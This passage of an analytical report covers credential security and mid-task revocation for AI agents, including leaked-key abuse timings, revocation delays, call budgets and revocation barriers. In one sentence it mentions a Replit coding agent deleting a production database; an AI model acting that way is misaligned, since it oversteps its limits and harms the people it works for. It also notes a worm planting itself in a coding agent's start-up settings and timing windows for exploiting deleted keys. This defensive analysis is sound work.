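Older tests on GitHub gave similar results. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* recorded the first abuse after one minute. Abuse of real leaked keys may be somewhat worse than planted keys suggest. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that one attacker could probably recognise AWS accounts that researchers used repeatedly, and avoided them.

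Attackers can also move quickly once they have a working key. In an intrusion reported in Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), the attackers went from stealing a credential to running their own code in the victim's account in eight minutes, including identifying the administrators' accounts.

### Which lifetimes are short enough

The table combines these timings with the lifetimes discussed earlier to show the chance that a stolen token still works when an attacker first tries it, assuming it leaks at a random moment in its life. Eight minutes is the typical delay in Codatus's test, and 90 seconds is close to the slower end of the fast cases at CyberDesserts.

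| Token lifetime | Still valid after 8 minutes (public repository) | Still valid after 90 seconds (exposed server) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 70% |
| 15 minutes | 47% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 98% |
| 90 days | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

By Codatus's figures, a five-minute lifetime is therefore short enough for tokens that leak into public code, but 15 minutes is too long. I would not rely on the exact threshold, because most keys that attackers find today last for months, which has given them little reason to hurry, and Comparitech's one-minute case shows that they can be faster. A five-minute token would usually still work for a thief who reads it from a file on a live server. The 60-second Kubernetes tokens of He and Yu would expire before most of the thieves in the CyberDesserts test acted, though not before the quickest.

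Defenders can seldom respond before a token that lasts 15 minutes or less expires. CyberDesserts notes that AWS typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after the event, so a 15-minute token has often expired by the time its owner could see the misuse. In Codatus's test, AWS restricted the exposed keys only after 4.5 to 9 hours.

The table does not cover the TanStack case. The malicious code was running where the token arrived, so it could use the token immediately. Any lifetime long enough for the real release would also have been long enough for the thief.

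### Keeping the token away from other code

TanStack's first repairs closed the route into the release job. Masiero, in *After cyberattacks*, reports that the project removed the trigger that had run outsiders' code, turned off its caches and pinned every outside component in its workflows to an exact version. It also planned to let only core maintainers change workflows. These steps matter more than any change to the token, but a malicious component could still enter a job by another route.

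Linsley points out that once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can obtain a token that publishes. The tests and the build did not need permission to obtain one. hari7261's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* recommends withholding that permission by default and granting it only to a separate publishing job that loads no cached files.

A separate, clean publishing job would have stopped the attack as it happened, because the tests failed and the job would never have started. But if the altered files had left the tests working and put malicious code into the finished package, that job would have published it with a valid token. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, since a quieter attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

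Narrowing the token's scope has the same problem, because the job was supposed to publish new versions of the same packages the attacker did. To tell the versions apart, npm would need to know what each one should contain. A project could partly solve this by building the release on two separate machines and issuing a token for that exact file only if the results match, but both machines would have to avoid the poisoned cache.

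### Proof of possession inside the same job

If npm had required proof of possession, a thief could not have used the publishing token alone from another computer, but the malicious code at TanStack did not need to move the token. The private key would have been on the same machine, where the code could have read it along with the token or, if the key was in hardware, used it to sign.

More simply, the malicious code could also have made a new key pair and used the job's own permission to request a token tied to it. The signature would then have been correct, and npm would have had no reason to refuse the token. Proof of possession distinguishes between computers or keys, and the malicious code shared both with the real release.

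Binding credentials to a key would help more against the thefts that followed. The credential Grafana missed was still useful 60 hours later because the attacker could use it without access to Grafana's machines. If it had required a key held in hardware on those machines, the stolen copy would have failed. If the key had been in an ordinary file, the worm could have taken both the key and the credential, since it already collected private login keys.

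The same limit applies to an agent that holds its own token. The worm also added itself to the start-up settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it would run each time the agent started and could read any new token the agent received. A separate service like He and Yu's would keep the tokens from the worm, but the worm could still request anything the service would allow the agent.

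### Holding back new versions

A delay between publication and installation would have let the defenders use their one advantage, fast detection. Socket's scanner detected the malicious code in less than six minutes, and the first public report appeared in less than half an hour. If npm had held each new version for an hour, let scanners check it and blocked anything they flagged, Grafana's machines would probably never have received the malicious code. A company could also impose the delay itself by refusing to install versions less than a day old.

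The delay works only if someone examines the package while it waits. It also holds back urgent security fixes, so npm or the user would need an exception for them, which an attacker would try to use. Linsley considered having a person approve each publication instead. TanStack started two release jobs within a minute of each other on 11 May, and maintainers approving releases at that rate may stop reading them closely.

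A company could delay its agents' payments, deletions and published changes by a few minutes or hours and cancel any that look wrong. This would give it time to notice a theft before the action took effect, even if the token had already expired. A delay can't protect information that an agent may read immediately, because the thief has it as soon as the request succeeds.

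## Revoking an agent's authority in the middle of a task

A company that learns of a stolen token, or sees one of its agents misbehaving, has to cut off access while the task is still running. A thief's script can make thousands of calls before every service refuses the credential, and jobs the agent has already started may continue without it. Two papers from 2026 model these extra calls and unfinished jobs. The number of extra calls depends on how fast a revocation takes effect, which security researchers have measured at Google and Amazon.

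### How long a deleted key keeps working

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials that the security company Aikido ran on Google's cloud over two days. In each trial, Aikido created an API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

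A key deletion reaches Google's servers at different times, so a request still succeeds if it lands on a server that has not yet received it. A thief whose request is refused can therefore try again. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. Aikido also ran five trials from machines in three regions. The median success rate over the whole period was 22 per cent from Singapore and about 49 per cent from the eastern United States and western Europe.

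When an owner deletes a key, Google's console removes it from view and displays a message that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests". The owner can't speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished. Google first declined to fix the problem Aikido reported, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

Google rejected deleted service-account keys, which programs use to log in, after about five seconds, and a newer type of key for its Gemini models after about a minute. The size of Google's network therefore doesn't explain a delay of 16 minutes.

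AWS warns that permission changes take "several seconds or longer" to reach the servers that enforce them. For AWS's key-management service, *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* gives a delay that is typically less than a few seconds but sometimes several minutes. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys kept working for four seconds. That was long enough to create new credentials with them, and deleting the old key does not cancel the new credentials.

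Even if an owner deletes a Google API key as soon as it leaks, the key keeps working, at the median, for longer than a 15-minute token lasts. Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching for use of the key during that time. The delay also defeats the purpose of making a Google key for each task and deleting it afterwards, because a two-minute task would leave behind a key that worked for another quarter of an hour. Aikido limited its own request rate, so an attacker sending requests faster might keep finding servers that still accept the key for longer than Aikido did.

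### Counting calls instead of minutes

A revocation delay of a few seconds sounds short, but Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that agents have made time the wrong unit. Vladyslav Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, counts the operations that a credential still allows after its issuer revokes it. If nothing but expiry stops the agent, and it makes v calls a second, the largest possible number is

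v × TTL

A person who makes one request a second could make 60 requests before a 60-second key expires. An agent making 100 calls a second could make 6,000, and software making 10,000 calls a second could make 600,000.

An agent built on a language model usually waits for the model between calls, so it may make only one every few seconds. A thief's script can make calls much faster because it doesn't have to wait for a model. Unit 42 found that services reselling access through stolen AI keys can make tens of millions of calls a day. Ten million a day is about 116 a second, although each service probably spreads them over many keys.

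The table applies Parakhin's method to the measured delays, assuming a rate of 100 calls a second. The figures are upper limits, because some servers reject a deleted key sooner than others.

| Deleted credential | Time it still worked | Calls at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, longest trial | 23 minutes | 138,000 |
| Google API key, median | 16 minutes | 96,000 |
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | 6,000 |
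| Google service-account key | 5 seconds | 500 |
| AWS access key | 4 seconds | 400 |

Parakhin's limits come from processor design. In a computer with several processors, each keeps its own copy of the data it uses often, and when one processor changes its copy, the others become out of date. A token is similarly a copy of a permission as it stood when the issuer signed it. Parakhin matches four ways of handling out-of-date copies to four ways of revoking a credential.

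| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | The issuer notifies every holder | v × network delay |
| Checking on use | The agent checks with the issuer at intervals | v × (network delay + check interval) |
| Expiry | The credential runs out | v × TTL |
| Fixed budget | The credential allows n uses, then needs renewal | n |

Of these limits, only the one on the number of uses does not depend on the agent's speed. If an agent is limited to 50 uses and has made 30 calls when the issuer revokes its credential, it can make 20 more before the issuer refuses to renew. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but gets no extra calls. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, had already suggested limiting agents' credentials by the number of uses.

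A smaller budget means more renewals. If a renewal takes one tick, the simulation's unit of time, Parakhin puts the overhead at 1/n for a budget of n, or 2 per cent for a budget of 50 and 10 per cent for a budget of ten. With a budget of one, the agent would ask the issuer before every call, which gives the tightest limit and the most traffic.

### Three simulated scenarios

Parakhin tested the four strategies in a simulation that advances in ticks. Each strategy ran ten times in each of three scenarios, with different seeds (the starting values for the random choices), for 120 runs in all.

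In the first scenario, ten agents handle payments, with authority passed down through three levels. Each agent has a 50 per cent chance of acting in any tick, and the issuer revokes access at tick 100. In the second, a single agent copies sales records at a constant 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. In the third, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 calls per tick, and a monitoring program detects the increase and revokes its access. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls.

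| Scenario | Immediate invalidation | Checking on use | Expiry | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Sales records | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Sudden burst | 108 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16 |

The results for the sales scenario match the formulas exactly. At 100 calls per tick, immediate invalidation allows 500 calls because it takes five ticks, and a 60-tick lifetime allows 6,000. Nothing in this scenario is random, so all ten runs were identical, and the program could hardly have produced anything else. Parakhin treats the match as confirmation that the limits are exact, but it shows only that the code follows the formulas, which real systems may or may not do.

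One comparison in that row is also uneven, because the scenario sets the network delay at five ticks but the calculation for checking on use uses one tick, plus 23 ticks between checks. With a five-tick delay, the result would be 2,800 instead of 2,400.

Parakhin's main result is that the budget cut unauthorised calls from 6,000 to 50, a factor of 120. That factor follows from the chosen settings. At 100 calls per tick, a budget of 50 lasts half a tick, so the simulation compares a half-tick credential with a 60-tick one. If a tick is one second, each agent has to renew its half-tick credential twice a second, and 100 such agents would need 200 new credentials a second. The prototype by He and Yu could get at most 240 AWS sessions a second.

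In the payments scenario, an agent that acts in half of all ticks takes about 120 ticks to use up its budget of 60, and the lifetime is also 120 ticks. With agents this slow, the budget and the expiry date gave much the same protection, though the budget's results varied more from run to run. A budget allows fewer calls than expiry only when the call rate times the lifetime (v × TTL) is greater than the number of permitted uses (n). With 50 uses and a 60-second lifetime, this happens when an agent makes more than about 0.8 calls a second.

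In the burst scenario, the notice of revocation took ten ticks to reach the agents, while a regular check detected the change within about two. Parakhin concludes that no ranking of the strategies holds everywhere. The expiry result in this scenario is not very informative, because the credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped at 300. The 2,950.8 calls and Parakhin's claimed 184-fold reduction therefore depend on when the run ended.

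The simulations had at most ten agents and no attacker who chose calls strategically, and they assumed that the issuer's records were always correct. No real issuer or verifier took part. Parakhin, the sole author, works at a company that sells identity software, but has published the code and acknowledges several of these limits.

### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own calls and contacts the issuer when its budget of fifty runs out. This works if the software around the language model enforces the count, even if the model misbehaves. But a thief who copies the credential will use other software and ignore the count. To protect against theft, the verifier has to count the calls and refuse any beyond the budget.

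A use budget is harder to enforce when many servers verify the credential. If a service runs on 20 servers and each keeps its own count, a thief who reaches all of them gets 1,000 calls from a 50-use credential. The servers could share one counter, but then every request needs a lookup in a central record, which signed tokens were meant to avoid. During that lookup, a server could also check whether the issuer has revoked the credential and, if so, reject the thief's next call. A budget is therefore most useful when a single gateway handles all of an agent's requests but the issuer is far away or sometimes unavailable.

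Parakhin counts only the calls made after revocation, which leaves out the detection delay D. The companies that Akeyless surveyed estimated that they would take 14 hours to detect a compromised agent. At 100 calls a second, a thief would make about five million calls in that time, so the difference between 6,000 and 50 calls after revocation hardly matters. The issuer would keep renewing the budget throughout those 14 hours because no one would have detected the theft yet.

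A cap on total calls for the whole task would also limit the damage from undetected theft. If a task normally needs about 150 calls, the issuer could allow 200 and refuse any renewal without a new approval. A thief could make at most 200 calls. Those calls would use up the real agent's allowance, and the agent's unexpected failure might lead somebody to investigate. The owner has to estimate the number of calls in advance, which is easier for routine work than for an open-ended search.

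A count of calls is also a poor measure of harm. The thief in the Cloudflare case copied the text of its support cases in one bulk export. At TanStack, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, and a budget that allowed two genuine releases of all 42 packages would have allowed them too. Parakhin gives the example of a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database, which can take a single command. Parakhin accepts that a budget limits the number of operations but not their effect, and that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

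Verifiers could count something closer to the harm, such as money spent, records returned or files deleted. A service can check how many records it is about to return, so it could count a query for 10,000 customers as 10,000 uses. Neither kind of budget takes back what the agent has already read. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has them after its credential stops working.

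### Sending revocations to the verifiers

In Parakhin's immediate invalidation, the issuer notifies the agents and waits for each to confirm. One offline agent can delay the whole process, and a thief with a copied token will never confirm. If the issuer notified the verifiers instead, revocation would not depend on the thief's cooperation.

Issuers and verifiers could revoke tokens mid-task while keeping the speed of signed tokens. Each verifier subscribes to messages from the issuer and stores the identifier of every revoked token. When a request arrives, the verifier also checks this local list for the token. It can delete each entry once the token would have expired. If the issuer revoked each of the 100,000 daily tokens in Artis's example when its task ended, and the tokens lasted a day, the list would hold about 100,000 entries, or a few megabytes.

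Such messages would let tokens last longer and still be revoked early. A three-hour task could use one token instead of 36 five-minute ones, and a short outage at the issuer would not interrupt it. However, a longer-lived token gives a thief more time if nobody notices the theft. Suppose that tokens last six hours and a revocation takes one minute to reach every verifier. A theft noticed after ten minutes gives the thief about 11 minutes, but an unnoticed one gives three hours on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. In the exposure-window formula, the messages shorten R but not D.

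A verifier also needs to know when revocation messages have stopped arriving, because a broken connection looks the same as a day without revocations. The issuer can send a signal every few seconds even when it has nothing to report. If a minute passes without one, the verifier can ask the issuer about each token or refuse risky requests. If it kept accepting tokens as usual, it could accept revoked ones, just as browsers that ignore a failed status check can accept revoked certificates.

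*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard for API keys with built-in revocation, under which a leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". At 100 calls a second, a thief could make at most 6,000 calls after the discovery, compared with 96,000 with a Google key at the median delay. In Codatus's test of keys in public repositories, the first outside use came after six minutes, so a scanner that found the key within five minutes would have had time to revoke it under this standard.

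Every service that accepts the keys would have to take part. A company can require this of its own services, but an agent also uses many services run by others, and each of those has its own delay between a revocation and the last request it accepts.

### Jobs that continue without the credential

Revoking a credential, even instantly, stops only the requests that need it. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an agent's work can outlast the credential that started it, using an example with a queue, a reservation and a worker program that serves two owners.

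Suppose a sales department's agent reserves a block of hotel rooms and queues a job with the hotel company to confirm and pay for the block at midnight. That afternoon, the sales manager cancels the task. The task service confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. At midnight, the hotel company's worker program still runs the job and pays, because the queue accepted the job while the token was valid and nothing checks the token again.

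Each of the signals that reassured the sales manager was accurate but covered only part of the work.

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted the request | The work continues, or finishes before the request takes effect |
| The agent's process exits | That process has stopped | Remote jobs, timers and delegated credentials still act |
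| The issuer revokes the token | Services that check will refuse it | Credentials derived from the token and jobs already accepted still work |
| One service reports no open work | Its own list was empty at that moment | A message on its way from another service arrives afterwards |

The agent protocols MCP and A2A both define cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour. Zhu and Wang don't criticise this, since a remote service may already have passed the point where it can stop, but they object to treating the reply as proof that the work has ended.

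Like revocation, token expiry does not cancel jobs that an agent has already scheduled. An agent with a five-minute token can schedule a payment for next month, and the payment stays valid after the token expires. The short lifetime limits when someone can create such jobs, so the owner knows that any damaging ones date from those five minutes.

Shutting down the worker would stop the payment but also the finance department's jobs. Leaving the worker running and marking the task as finance's would keep the sales department's cancelled authority in effect under finance's name. Zhu and Wang want to close every job that depends on the sales approval and keep those that have their own valid approval.

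### A barrier at each service

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to move the check to the last moment before an action takes effect. They call each source of authority, such as the sales manager's approval, a root, and give it a version number. Revocation then has five steps.

1. The issuer raises the root's number, say from 7 to 8, and stops issuing or extending any authority under version 7. It also fixes the list of services where version-7 work could still act, and the list of messages already on their way between them.
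2. Each service sets up a barrier at the point where an action becomes final. From then on it refuses any payment, deletion or other protected action that relies on version 7, even if it accepted the job earlier.
3. Each service goes through its remaining version-7 jobs. It ends them, records that they took effect before the barrier, or moves them to another valid approval.
4. The services match every listed message with exactly one outcome, which is that the destination accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
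5. Each service signs a report, and a separate program combines the reports into a verdict.

In the hotel example, the payment service would check the version number at midnight and refuse the request. The fourth step covers the case where one service reports an empty list just before sending a message and another reports an empty list just before receiving it, so that both reports are true but a job is missed.

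The verdict can be that the old authority can no longer act, that something is still open, or that the outcome is unknown. If any job is known to be open, the verdict is "still open", even if some services haven't answered. If no job is known to be open but a service hasn't answered, the verdict is "unknown", however long the coordinator has waited. An ordinary shutdown script may instead give up after 30 seconds and report success.

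Jobs with more than one approval follow a stricter rule. If sales revokes its approval of a job that finance also approved, and either approval was enough, the job can continue under finance's approval only after the service has checked that approval again and recorded the switch. If the job needed both approvals, it ends.

A payment that reaches a service after the issuer has raised the number but before the service's barrier is in place still goes through, and the service has to record a receipt for it. Each service therefore has its own revocation delay, and Zhu and Wang do not measure how long that delay would be in practice. If a barrier spread through a service's machines as slowly as Google's key deletions do, payments could still go through for many minutes.

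### How far the tests reach

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it through 17 cases. The most informative cases all used the same late action. A separate worker process scheduled it, received and confirmed a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Also raised the version number | 1 | Accepted |
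| Also set up the barrier | 2 | Refused |
| Set up the barrier, then restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| Set up the barrier while another process held old records | 1 | Refused |

The action was already scheduled before the controller did anything, so the comparison isolates the barrier as the cause of the refusals. The remaining cases included missing reports, jobs that needed two approvals and attempts to reopen a finished message. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance.

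They also wrote a second program, which shares no code with the first, to check the recorded traces, and it agreed with all 17 results. They then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut-off, and recalculated the fingerprints so that the records still looked intact. The second program rejected all 44, so it was checking the order and meaning of events as well as the fingerprints.

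The perfect scores show that the program works as designed under conditions that Zhu and Wang chose, but they don't measure how often real shutdowns would succeed. The tests contacted no outside service. The services named in the cases were labels for kinds of service, and the "payments" were entries in a local file. Zhu and Wang tested their method against cancellation alone and the version number alone, but they compared it with token revocation and process exit only by argument.

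Zhu and Wang also prove that a positive verdict is never false, provided that several conditions hold. The most demanding is that every route to a protected action passes through a listed service that can set up a barrier. An agent that emails a supplier to place an order, for example, uses a route without a barrier. If a service can neither list its open jobs nor refuse old ones, a positive verdict is impossible, and Zhu and Wang argue that no other method could do better from the same information. Most agents use at least a few outside services that have no obvious reason to add such barriers yet, so for now the method suits a company that controls most of the services its agents act on.

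Such a company could adopt parts of the idea without the full protocol. It could deny task tokens the right to create new credentials or schedules, which are the easiest ways to outlast a token. If an agent needs to schedule work, the service could store the task's identity with the job and check, when the job runs, that the task is still authorised.

The same check should cover payments and deletions that the company holds for review. A held payment no longer needs the agent's token, so revoking the token will not cancel it.

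### Half-finished work

Revoking a credential in the middle of a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records between databases, deleting each original after copying it. If it loses access after 600, both databases are incomplete. Similarly, if an agent has taken money from one account but not yet added it to another, revocation would block the deposit.

Zhu and Wang's verdict covers only future actions, and they treat repairing the effects of earlier ones as a separate job with its own approval. The owner therefore needs a new credential to finish or reverse an unfinished change, and a record of where the agent stopped. A stolen token makes this harder, because the thief's changes are mixed with the agent's.

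Like a failed token renewal, a budget can interrupt a task when nothing is wrong. If a payment takes two calls and a budget of 49 calls runs out between them, the agent has to renew before it can finish, and an outage at the issuer would leave the payment half made. The issuer could set each budget to run out only after a complete step, and services could combine the two halves of a payment into a single call that either succeeds or fails as a whole.
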